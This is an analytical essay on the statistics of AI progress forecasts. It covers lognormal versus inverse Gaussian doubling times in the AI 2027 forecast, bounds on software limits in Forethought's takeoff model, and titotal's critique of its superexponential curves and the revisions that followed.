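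The "inverse" in "inverse Gaussian" refers to swapping the roles of time and distance. The normal describes how far Y has moved by a fixed time, while the inverse Gaussian describes how long Y takes to move a fixed distance. The name is misleading because, as Wolfram's documentation points out, the inverse Gaussian is not the distribution of 1/X when X is normal. Putting a normal on a constant growth rate and converting to a doubling time therefore gives a different distribution. For the same process, *Approximating the first passage time density from data using generalized Laguerre polynomials* (2022) gives a lognormal for the size of the quantity at a fixed time and an inverse Gaussian for the time it takes to reach a fixed size.

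Marshall and Olkin (2007) trace the inverse Gaussian distribution to papers by Schrödinger and Smoluchowski in 1915, and its use in studies of population growth to Hadwiger in 1940. Buchen and colleagues also tested the distribution by simulation. They drew past returns on the stock index at random until the simulated investment had doubled, recorded how long that took, and repeated this 5,000 times. The times closely followed an inverse Gaussian even though the simulation did not assume normal returns, because the sum of many independent returns is roughly normal.

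The formula also shows why someone might object to a lognormal doubling time. For a very short doubling time t, the steady drift contributes almost nothing, so nearly all of the ln 2 gain must come from luck. The probability of that shrinks roughly like exp(−K/(2t)), where K is the shape parameter. As t approaches zero, this falls much faster than the left tail of any lognormal. If doubling times come from this process, a lognormal must therefore overstate the chance of extremely short ones. How short they must be before the difference is noticeable depends on the parameter values.

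### The dispute over AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), prepared for *AI 2027*, estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Its more detailed model starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the months needed to close several remaining gaps. One gap is in time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate.

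Two of the inputs are doubling times for this horizon, and both are lognormal. The current doubling time, as of March 2025, has an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic based it on measured trends, which ranged from a doubling every 7 months since 2019 to one every 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. The later doubling time applies once AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, and its interval is much wider, 0.5 to 18 months. To get it, they "intuitively aggregate" three adjustments: the trend might speed up or slow down, the tasks would differ from METR's, and AI might meet the milestone before its measured horizon got that far.

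A commenter objected that a lognormal is the wrong distribution for a doubling time. The commenter wrote that it "massively inflates" the probability of very low values compared with an inverse Gaussian of equal mean and variance, and so makes superhuman coders look closer. The commenter cited a 2015 paper on doubling times in the journal *Stochastic Analysis and Applications* and linked to a plot of one distribution's cumulative probability divided by the other's. Lifland had trouble interpreting the plot. He had the AI model Claude draw his lognormal against a matched inverse Gaussian and replied that the two looked "very similar".

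The disagreement seems to come from a mistake in the formula behind the commenter's plot. The formula compares a lognormal with mean 4.48 and variance 34.5 to an inverse Gaussian with mean 4.48 and shape parameter 34, which has a variance of only 2.6. Matching the lognormal's variance requires a shape parameter of 2.6, so the commenter seems to have entered the variance where the shape parameter belonged. The lognormal gives a 16% chance of a value below 1, while the plotted inverse Gaussian gives about 1 in 200,000. An inverse Gaussian with the correct variance gives 18%, slightly more than the lognormal. Most of the apparent inflation therefore came from comparing a wide distribution with a narrow one.

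The commenter then narrowed the charge to the later doubling time, this time using a correctly matched inverse Gaussian (mean 7.97 months, shape parameter 1.315), and acknowledged that its 80% interval, 0.44 to 18.7 months, was very similar to the lognormal's. The commenter now argued that this input was so spread out that its uncertainty, rather than any estimate of the growth rate, produced the fast outcomes. Under a test the commenter took from the 2015 paper, the mean divided by the shape parameter should be far below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. The current doubling time passes with a ratio of 0.28, but the later one fails with a ratio of 6.1.

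In terms of the growth process, that ratio equals σ²/(ν ln 2), so the test requires σ²/2 to be much smaller than ν. This means growth has to come mainly from drift, with only modest noise.

### Testing the narrower charge

The numbers below are original calculations. They use the published 80% interval and the standard formula for the inverse Gaussian's cumulative probability, which, as *statmod*, a paper on software for the distribution, explains, combines two normal probabilities. For a mean M and a shape parameter K, the chance of a doubling time below t is

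Φ(√(K/t) (t/M − 1)) + exp(2K/M) × Φ(−√(K/t) (t/M + 1))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. The last row shows a lognormal with the same median as the original but a narrower interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way instead of 6.

| Later doubling time | 80% interval (months) | Median | Mean | Below 0.1 months | Below 0.5 months | Below 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
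| Lognormal, as published | 0.5 to 18 | 3.0 | 7.97 | 0.75% | 10% | 22% |
| Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance | 0.44 to 18.7 | 2.1 | 7.97 | 0.03% | 12% | 29% |
| Lognormal, narrower | 1 to 9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.004% | 1.8% | 10% |

The commenter was right about the far tail. Switching to the inverse Gaussian cuts the chance of a doubling time below 0.1 months, or about three days, by a factor of more than 20. But the two curves cross at about a third of a month, and above that the inverse Gaussian gives fast doublings more probability. Its median is almost a month shorter, so switching to correct a bias towards fast timelines would make the typical simulated future faster.

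The far tail hardly matters to this forecast because it affects less than 1% of runs and changes those by only about two months. With the other inputs at their medians, the time horizon has to double about five times to close the gap, which takes half a month at 0.1 months per doubling and two and a half months at 0.5. By comparison, Lifland's medians for the other gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback, add up to about two years at the 2024 pace of progress.

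Narrowing the range has a much larger effect. With a factor of 3 instead of 6, the chance of a doubling time below half a month falls from 10% to 1.8%, and even the chance of one below 0.1 months is lower than under the inverse Gaussian. The range for the current doubling time is narrower still, so the choice of family makes little difference there. The median is 4.74 months with the lognormal and 4.72 with the matched inverse Gaussian. It isn't surprising that the curves looked alike to Lifland. Reliability engineers, who study how long products last, have also treated these distributions as close substitutes. *The Inverse Gaussian Distribution as a Lifetime Model* (1977) proposed the inverse Gaussian for products that tend to fail early, which the lognormal had often modeled well.

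Moving to an inverse Gaussian can make the typical doubling either faster or much slower, depending on what the modeller holds fixed. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the two ends of an interval. They did not estimate the mean of 7.97 months, which results from the lognormal's long right tail and sits at its 76th percentile. If a modeller keeps that mean but makes the inverse Gaussian as narrow, relative to its mean, as the one for the current doubling time, the median rises from 3 months to 7. The commenter recognised that raising the shape parameter would make the forecast much later in this way, and said it wasn't necessarily how to fix the model. For comparison, METR's time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

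Lifland revised the forecast in May 2025 in response to other criticisms, making seven changes but keeping the lognormals. In the detailed model, the largest effect came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the median date by eight months. The group later found that a bug in how the original program calculated AI's contribution to research had shifted the median by about nine months. By the end of the year, the group had replaced the whole forecast with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and attributed a shift of roughly three to five years to the improvements since April.

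### Random growth or an unknown rate

A more basic objection to using the inverse Gaussian here is that its spread comes from random growth. Lifland and Jurkovic's later doubling time is spread out because they don't know how much the trend will change or how different the tasks will be.

Reading the wide interval as random growth gives absurd results. With a mean of 7.97 months and a shape parameter of 1.315, the logarithm of the time horizon would rise by an average of 0.09 a month, with a standard deviation of 0.60, so the horizon would shrink in 44% of months. Nobody in the argument believed anything like that, and it's impossible if the horizon is that of the best AI so far. The commenter's ratio test detected this problem. The test shows that the interval can't represent noise in a growth process, but the interval may still be a reasonable description of two people's uncertainty.

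The difference becomes large over several doublings. With random growth, slow and fast spells partly cancel. Buchen and colleagues' scaling rule implies that the time for n doublings has n times the mean and n² times the shape parameter, so its spread relative to the mean shrinks by a factor of √n. If the rate is unknown but constant, there is no cancelling, because if the first doubling is fast, so are all the others. *AI 2027*'s program takes this second approach, drawing one doubling time for each simulated future and applying it to the whole gap, apart from a possible speeding up or slowing down of the trend.

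For five doublings, without any such change in the trend, the results are:

| Assumption about the later doubling time | Mean total time | Median total time | Chance of finishing within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lognormal draw for all five doublings | 40 months | 15 months | 26% |
| One inverse Gaussian draw for all five doublings | 40 months | 10 months | 35% |
| Random growth throughout | 40 months | 25 months | 4% |

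Changing the distribution family raises the chance of a very fast outcome from 26% to 35%, while attributing the spread to random growth cuts it to 4%. Modelers who choose the inverse Gaussian because of the process behind it should therefore simulate that process, or at least draw a new doubling time at each step. Drawing a single value and repeating it leaves out the randomness that justified using the inverse Gaussian.

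Even when growth is random, the modeller has to know what kind of randomness it is. *Phenomenology of stochastic exponential growth* (2017) notes that most work on random exponential growth assumes geometric Brownian motion, under which the spread of sizes relative to the average keeps widening over time. But in measurements of individual microbial cells growing between divisions, the distribution of size relative to the average stops changing after a while. Two processes that both grow exponentially on average can therefore have quite different noise, and the noise determines the distribution of doubling times. For AI, there are only a few years of measurements from a small number of major models, which is very little data for estimating the noise.

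Takeoff adds another difficulty because the drift changes as AI speeds up research. This is equivalent to replacing the fixed level that Y must reach with a curved boundary. According to *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024), explicit formulas for the time to reach a boundary exist only when the boundary is constant or a straight line. A program can still simulate the process, but the resulting distribution of times won't be an inverse Gaussian, and the modeller has no reason to use one as an input.

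For a constant but unknown growth rate, the process that matters is whatever determines the rate. In the central equation of most takeoff models, the growth rate is δ · E^λ · A^(−β), so its logarithm is

ln δ + λ ln E − β ln A

If a modeller knows the exponents and the current level of software, and has independent lognormal distributions for researchers' productivity δ and research effort E, then the growth rate and doubling time are both lognormal. Deriving the shape from the growth equation therefore gives the same distribution the commenter objected to, and the modeller still has to justify the lognormal inputs.

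A modeller can also include both kinds of spread. For each simulated future, the program would draw a long-run growth rate from a distribution chosen by judgment, then let growth fluctuate around that rate by an amount estimated from data. Uncertainty about the long-run rate would cause most of the spread over many doublings, while the fluctuations would matter mainly for the next one or two.

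## The case for wider ranges and heavier tails

For *AI 2027*'s doubling times, the width of the range affected the forecast more than the distribution family did. Some critics think modellers make their ranges too narrow and object to hard bounds, which rule out outcomes by assumption.

A hard bound is a much stronger claim than a low probability. If the distribution for an input stops at 16, then 17 is impossible in every run, whatever later evidence shows. This matters when modellers use new measurements to filter their simulations. After METR estimated in November 2026 how much faster Anthropic was making progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the part of the speed-up due to AI (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the group's most aggressive August distribution had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. With slightly tighter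 bounds, none of the simulated futures might have matched.

### Where 6 to 16 orders of magnitude came from

The bounds on the distance to effective limits are the most doubtful in Forethought's model. The first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, up to the efficiency of human learning, are at least based on rough estimates of the computation involved. For the other 4 to 10, Davidson asked various people to suggest ways learning could become more efficient than the brain's and guess the size of each gain, then had others review the answers.

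| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | Reasoning behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data than one lifetime provides | 10–100,000 | A rule for training language models, applied to the brain |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10 | People spend at most 8 hours a day on focused learning |
| Better data | 3–300 | Guess |
| Algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | Guess |
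| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 | Doubling the computation is worth about 30 IQ points, so 100 points is worth a factor of 10 |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3–30 | Guess |
| Better coordination between AIs | 3–10 | Guess |

The rule in the first row is about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second, which is far too little by that standard. At the high end, the four guesses account for 7 of the 14 orders of magnitude.

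Davidson and Houlden originally summed the high ends to 12 orders of magnitude and reduced this to 10 to allow for overlap. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the high ends add up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the upper bound at 10. The allowance for overlap therefore doubled from two orders of magnitude to four, without any new evidence about overlap.

Another critic asked why better data could make learning up to 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or 3 million times, and why a better learning algorithm couldn't make it 3 million times as efficient either. The critic found nothing in the paper that ruled out such gains, and known physical limits barely constrain them.

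Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, to estimate how much more efficient computer chips could become. The limit allows roughly 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, and today's chips perform about 10^13, so they could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could go further because it avoids erasing information. No comparable law limits software. The same note estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, "possibly more", but it takes its figure of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, so it isn't independent support for their range.

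Davidson conceded most of this. He described the "fundamental improvements" row as essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements, and especially ungrounded. He agreed that the uncertainty about the limits was much larger than his simulation allowed, and that it would be fair to use a much wider range and give more probability to very dramatic outcomes. The August 2025 version of the Forethought paper calls the distance to the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty".

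The paper gives one historical reason for doubting large gains. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no clear case of a much larger gain. Finnveden objected that this measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability. The model's limits concern how much more capable AI can become with the same compute, and there may be much more room for that kind of gain. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument, and knew of no data on capability gains with compute held fixed.

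Finnveden also cited the cost of transistors as a precedent for large gains. It fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted that he had cherry-picked the example. Davidson replied that chips started out far worse than what evolution had produced, whereas the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude start from the level of the brain. That seems a fair reason not to treat transistors as typical, but it doesn't set an upper bound for software.

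### Raising the ceiling

Davidson then reran the model with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10, so the total distance ranged from 6 to 22 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of AI progress within one year, or within four months, barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of fifteen years in four months rose from about 0% to about 10%. Davidson thought 16 was too high but still a reasonable choice.

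Finnveden had a helpful way of seeing where the ten-year result comes from, which was to switch off parts of the model:

| Version of the model | Chance of ten years of progress in one year |
|---|---|
| No ceiling on software | about 60% |
| r set to 3.6, its highest value | about 60% |
| r drawn as usual but constant until software reaches the ceiling | about 33% |
| Default | about 20% |

The first figure is close to the chance that r, the returns to software research, starts above 1. Without a ceiling, progress in those runs keeps accelerating and soon passes any target. The second is the chance that the limits are more than ten years of progress away. The third is roughly the product of the first two, because both conditions have to hold. The default is even lower because r begins to fall immediately, so progress slows well before it reaches the limits.

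Finnveden suggested allowing for this slowdown by requiring limits at least 11 years away and an r of at least 1.5. Under the default distributions, these conditions have chances of 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. With the limits between 6 and 22 years away, the chance of meeting the first condition rises to 69% and the product to 27%, an increase similar to the one Davidson found.

Widening the range for the limits on software improvement can raise the ten-year probability a lot. But even if software could improve forever, that probability would be only about 60%, because r starts below 1 in many of the other runs.

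How r falls matters about as much as where the ceiling is. Keeping r constant until the ceiling adds 13 points to the ten-year result, slightly more than Davidson's rerun did. In the default model, a run that starts with r = 1.2 stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the limits, while one that starts at 3.6 accelerates for almost three-quarters of the way. Davidson suspects that the model lets runs with high r accelerate for too long. If r started at 4 and the limits were 15 orders of magnitude away, the model would keep r above 1 for about 11 orders of magnitude, but he thinks r could well drop below 1 after only a few.

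A modeller could also replace the hard bounds with tails. The table below, calculated for this report, shows the chance that the limits allow a given amount of progress, whether or not that progress happens. The last row uses an invented range to represent someone much less certain than Davidson and Houlden.

| Distance to limits, in years of recent AI progress | Median | Less than 3 | More than 10 | More than 15 | More than 30 |
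|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 to 16 | 11 | 0 | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| Uniform, 6 to 22 | 14 | 0 | 75% | 44% | 0 |
| Lognormal, 80% interval 6 to 16 | 9.8 | 0.1% | 48% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Lognormal, 80% interval 4 to 40 | 12.6 | 5% | 60% | 42% | 17% |

Replacing the uniform distribution with a lognormal that has the same two endpoints lowers the median from 11 years to 9.8, so software is less likely to have room for ten years of progress. Room for 30 years becomes possible, but the chance is only 1 in 500. Heavier tails make little difference here unless the modeller also widens the interval. A wider interval should extend downwards too, so the last row includes a 5% chance that software runs out of room within three years of progress.

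### Could progress be 30 times as fast?

Davidson and Houlden claim that, without a major paradigm shift, AI progress over a year won't be 30 times as fast as it has been recently. No run of the simulation could have shown progress that fast, because the upper bound on the limits rules it out.

The claim is about how long rapid progress lasts, not its top speed. In 12% of the runs in Forethought's model, ten years of progress happen in four months, which is 30 times the recent pace. That pace doesn't last a whole year because software reaches the limit of how far it can improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, or possibly more, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. At that speed, software would improve by 16 orders of magnitude in less than two months.

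The claim depends on whether software could improve by 30 orders of magnitude. The high ends of all the paper's estimates add up to only 20, even without subtracting for overlap. Granting the critic a factor of 3 million for both better data and fundamental improvements brings the total to 29. Forethought's estimates for software, chip technology and chip production together exceed 30, but only if solar power in space captures all of the sun's energy, which won't happen within a year of automating AI research.

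The conclusion is therefore better supported than the guesses behind the upper bound would suggest, but "won't" is still too strong. Under the invented lognormal from 4 to 40, there is a 17% chance that software has enough room. Progress would also have to accelerate, because even the highest initial speed-up, 32 for software, is only 16 for AI progress as a whole. With a 58% chance that r is above 1, the overall chance of 30 years of progress in one year would be at most about 10%, which is unlikely but well worth mentioning. The conclusion also makes an exception for a paradigm shift, which Davidson and Houlden consider the more likely route.

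### The slow tail

The same objection applies to the low end of the range. Every run of the model assumes that software can improve by at least six orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, but the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one. Software could also stall before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the model understates both tails because it leaves out a sudden new form of progress and the possibility that the current approach to AI stops working soon after it automates research.

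Getting both tails right matters for planning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that it will and has no fallback.

Forecasters who start from the same model can still disagree enormously about the slow tail. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for an Automated Coder, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

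| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other and the medians within about two years, but the late dates are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's output and became slightly more confident, because three ways of calibrating it gave similar results. Lifland again moved his dates later to allow for the model's possible mistakes and omissions.

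Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which nearly doubled the chance of a date after January 2035. Halstead reasoned that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill, making it less useful for coding, and that the model must be missing something.

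Halstead directly changed how long the simulated futures take to get from an Automated Coder to AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely. So Halstead gave each simulated future a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and infinity. Halstead also gave each future a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another.

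The effect of these rules doesn't depend on the shape of the original distribution. The maximum halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three quarters. The minimum removes a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months. Both rules create clusters of takeoffs at exact lengths, such as two years. Nobody believes in these clusters, but they are a minor flaw, and Halstead explains the adjustment openly.

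Halstead's first adjustment made the tail of the arrival date heavier, but the second set made both tails of takeoff length thinner. This is sensible, since a known omission from a model justifies a wider distribution only if the missing factor could push the result either way. Automated hardware research can only shorten takeoff, and extra steps can only lengthen it. The adjustments also show how hard it is to guess which tail needs more weight. Lifland and Halstead had both added probability to late dates, but METR's estimate three months later was faster than expected.

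### Worlds that cannot happen

Wide tails can also fill a simulation with impossible futures. Before August 2026, the AI Futures Model included such futures because it let software improvements take effect without the time needed to train a new model. When Lifland and colleagues began simulating the training run explicitly, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Some of the model's fast tail had come from leaving out training time, and widening the input distributions would have added more of these impossibly fast takeoffs.

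Hard bounds on the inputs may not prevent this either. Suppose Forethought's model draws the highest allowed values for the speed-up, r and p, and the most distant limits. The first doubling of software then takes about three days. By the tenth doubling, less than two weeks into the run, AI progress is about 300 times as fast as in recent years, which is three times Davidson and colleagues' rough estimate of its theoretical top speed. Less extreme draws can exceed that top speed too. With a speed-up of 16, r = 2.5, the median value of p and limits 14 years away, progress eventually exceeds 100 times the recent pace. So the bounds allow speeds above the estimated top speed, but exclude distances to the limits that Davidson accepts are possible.

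A better approach is to constrain the model only where modellers have relevant knowledge. They know something about how long it takes to train and test new AI, so they can build in a minimum time for each improvement. They know very little about how far software can ultimately improve, so that distribution should have a long upper tail. Davidson's 2023 model similarly rejected combinations of inputs that contradicted present conditions, without narrowing the range of each input in advance.

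The remaining impossible runs distort some reported results more than others. If the result is the share of runs that pass a threshold, such as ten years of progress in one year, a run with absurdly distant limits counts only once. If 2% of runs are impossible, they can therefore shift the result by only about two percentage points. They can shift an average far more. Suppose software improves by a factor of 10^10 in 98% of runs and by a factor of 10^40 in the other 2%. The average is then 2 × 10^38, almost entirely because of the 2%. Modellers who use heavy tails should therefore report medians and probabilities, and avoid averages of anything that grows exponentially.

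## The case that the evidence cannot support detailed distributions

Widening an input's range doesn't correct for a wrong equation, and some critics of takeoff models think modellers are usually using a wrong one. Several equations fit the past about equally well but predict very different futures, so anyone who picks one and puts careful distributions on its inputs gets a forecast that looks much better informed than it is.

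The most thorough version of this argument came in June 2025, when a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. While the dispute over inverse Gaussian doubling times was about the shape of one input, titotal questioned whether the equations that used the lognormal inputs had any support, and mostly did not dispute the lognormals themselves.

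titotal concentrated on the simpler of the forecast's two methods, which extrapolates METR's time horizon. The horizon starts at 15 minutes for an 80% success rate, and a superhuman coder arrives soon after it reaches a target. Jurkovic's median target was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Each simulated future draws a doubling time and one of three curves. In Lifland's version, there is a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that all doublings take equally long, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% longer. The program then shortens the wait to allow for AI's help with research.

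### A curve that reaches infinity

Take the curve on which doublings keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes T months, the first n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The forecast's 80% interval for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months, even without help from AI. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it becomes infinite in under four years. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

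Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in 10T. The next table shows how long AI takes to reach Lifland's target of 10 years (about 20,000 working hours) if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI doesn't speed up research:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
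| 15 seconds | 22 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Dividing the starting horizon by sixty billion adds more than 13 years on the ordinary exponential curve, but only eight months on the other curve.

A curve with less than half the probability can still control the median date for a superhuman coder. Suppose 45% of futures get there by some date almost regardless of where they start. The median then needs only another 5 percentage points from the remaining 55%, so it depends on the fastest 9% of those futures and ignores the rest. In a simplified version of the model, with only two curves, the published range of doubling times, the 10-year target and no help from AI, the median waits are:

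| Probability that doublings keep getting shorter | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 months | 247 months |
| 25% | 66 months | 199 months |
| 45% | 57 months | 133 months |
| 60% | 51 months | 76 months |

At 45%, even an implausibly large change in the starting horizon moves the median by little more than six years. Above 50%, the shortening curve can determine the median by itself.

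Peter Johnson, another critic, ran the real program with different starting horizons. When he lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved only from 2027 to 2035. Lifland first replied that these two results were very different, but later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a fuller answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argue that the test changes the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the doubling time unchanged. In their view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, because extending the curve back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years there, and nobody would then forecast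 a superhuman coder soon.

The date when the curve reaches infinity is still sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes 5% less time, the curve reaches infinity after 20 times the length of the first doubling, or 90 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. At 15%, it takes 30 months. The original forecast used exactly 10% in every run on this curve, so its Monte Carlo simulation left out uncertainty about one of its most important numbers. Lifland added a distribution for it in the May 2025 revision.

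### Probabilities for whole equations

The 45% is part of a probability distribution over equations rather than over values of an input. The forecast is a mixture of the three curves. Its chance of a superhuman coder by a given date is the average of the chances the curves give, weighted by each curve's probability. Modellers can use past data to adjust these probabilities by multiplying the odds of one curve against another by how many times more probable the data are under the first curve than under the second.

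That last factor may be close to 1. titotal fitted the shortening curve to METR's 11 data points, then fitted a different curve that also grows faster than an exponential. Both had three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. But by 2030 the shortening curve reaches infinity, while the other gives a horizon of only a few months. Data like these barely change the odds that the modeller set by judgement, however carefully the modeller chooses the distributions for each curve's inputs.

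titotal made the same point more broadly by drawing six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring the data it didn't fit. One reached both Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets in mid-2026. METR's steady trend reached Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, and a curve that levelled off at 10 hours never reached either. titotal endorsed none of them. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on their own blog.

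Lifland and titotal disagreed about the case for the shortening curve. The original forecast cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, which titotal considered too short to show much. It also argued that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model. titotal showed that this weakens the case, because shrinking delays bring release dates closer together and make progress look faster than it is. Lifland withdrew that argument.

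Even so, Lifland and Kokotajlo now think 45% was too low. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They also expect skills such as planning and noticing mistakes to carry over from one long task to another, which would make later doublings easier.

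These are reasonable arguments that the curve bends upwards at some point, but they are much weaker evidence of when it bends or how sharply. Lifland tried to estimate both by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what the answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. A formula with a constant percentage can't match both figures, but the group kept it for its next model, with a median of 8%, because it hadn't found a better one that was equally simple. According to METR, changing this percentage could move the predicted date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

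The May 2025 revision also spread the probability over more curves. It assigned a 25% chance to doublings getting shorter immediately, a 10% chance to them getting longer, and a 65% chance to them staying constant for a while and then getting shorter once the horizon reached a randomly chosen length. titotal found this even harder to justify. Lifland's reason for the change was that the argument for easier doublings is stronger for long tasks. That makes sense, but the change also adds several probabilities that come from judgement alone.

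The choice of equation can matter even when everyone agrees on the values it connects. In the original program, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, at Lifland's median, 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. The curve joining these two numbers reached 3.1 halfway. Lifland had meant to apply the curve to the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1), which gives only 1.9 halfway. titotal exposed the error by extending the curve back to 2022, where its values meant AI tools were slowing research down. The error accounts for the nine-month shift in the median, and wider distributions for the two speeds wouldn't have revealed it.

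Together, the changes made in response to titotal and Johnson moved this method's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a normal amount of revision in a young field and point out that 30% is still a lot. Both are true, but a shift of more than two years caused by correcting errors and changing modelling choices also supports titotal's view that the original distribution was too confident.

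### Does the formality mislead?

titotal's other complaint was about presentation. The more detailed method in *AI 2027* is called "benchmarks and gaps", and its write-up shows a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench. The fit relied on a guessed maximum score of 2.0, well above the best human's estimated 1.5. When titotal let the data choose the maximum, the curve had almost levelled off already. Nor did the program use the fitted curve. It used each forecaster's own range for when AI would match the best human:

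| Source | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |

Lifland said the curve had informed these judgements, and the group has since made this clearer in the write-up. Adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is reasonable, particularly when the fit depends on a guess. But a reader who sees the curve and then the forecast will naturally assume that the curve produced the forecast.

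A critic raised a similar objection to Davidson and Houlden's paper on the software intelligence explosion, saying that its detail and apparent rigour were out of proportion to the evidence. The paper ran to about 40 pages, with a growth equation and a Monte Carlo simulation, yet much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from asking five researchers to guess. The critic expected most people to skim the paper and take its formality as a sign that the evidence narrowed down the answer. The problem was worse because the paper was described as an analysis of "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be.

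Davidson replied that the model was four lines of code and that most of the length came from estimating each input in several ways. He said that without the simulation, he would have understood the consequences of his guesses less well, and readers couldn't have tried different ones. Another commenter argued that an elaborate calculation is no more accurate than its worst input, so a rough guess might be better. Davidson answered that the inputs affect the result in simple ways, so the model doesn't amplify errors in them unpredictably.

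The discussion that followed gives Davidson's defence some support. Because the inputs and the reasons for them were public, Finnveden could find the mistake in Davidson's sum and work out what drove the ten-year result. Nobody could have done that from only a statement that ten years of progress in one year was "somewhat unlikely". But publishing the model only made it possible to correct the mistake, and the upper bound stayed the same.

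Davidson mostly agreed with the critic about presentation. He had cut some caveats from an earlier draft because reviewers found them excessive. In response to the critic, he made the paper more honest about its distributions without changing them. He removed the word "exactly", added a statement before the summary that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results, and noted that some of the possible gains over human learning could exceed his upper estimates.

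### What to use instead

titotal declined to offer another forecast. In physics, titotal wrote, a model should have strong conceptual support or match existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and the *AI 2027* model had neither. People should instead make plans that still work if AI develops very differently from what they expect.

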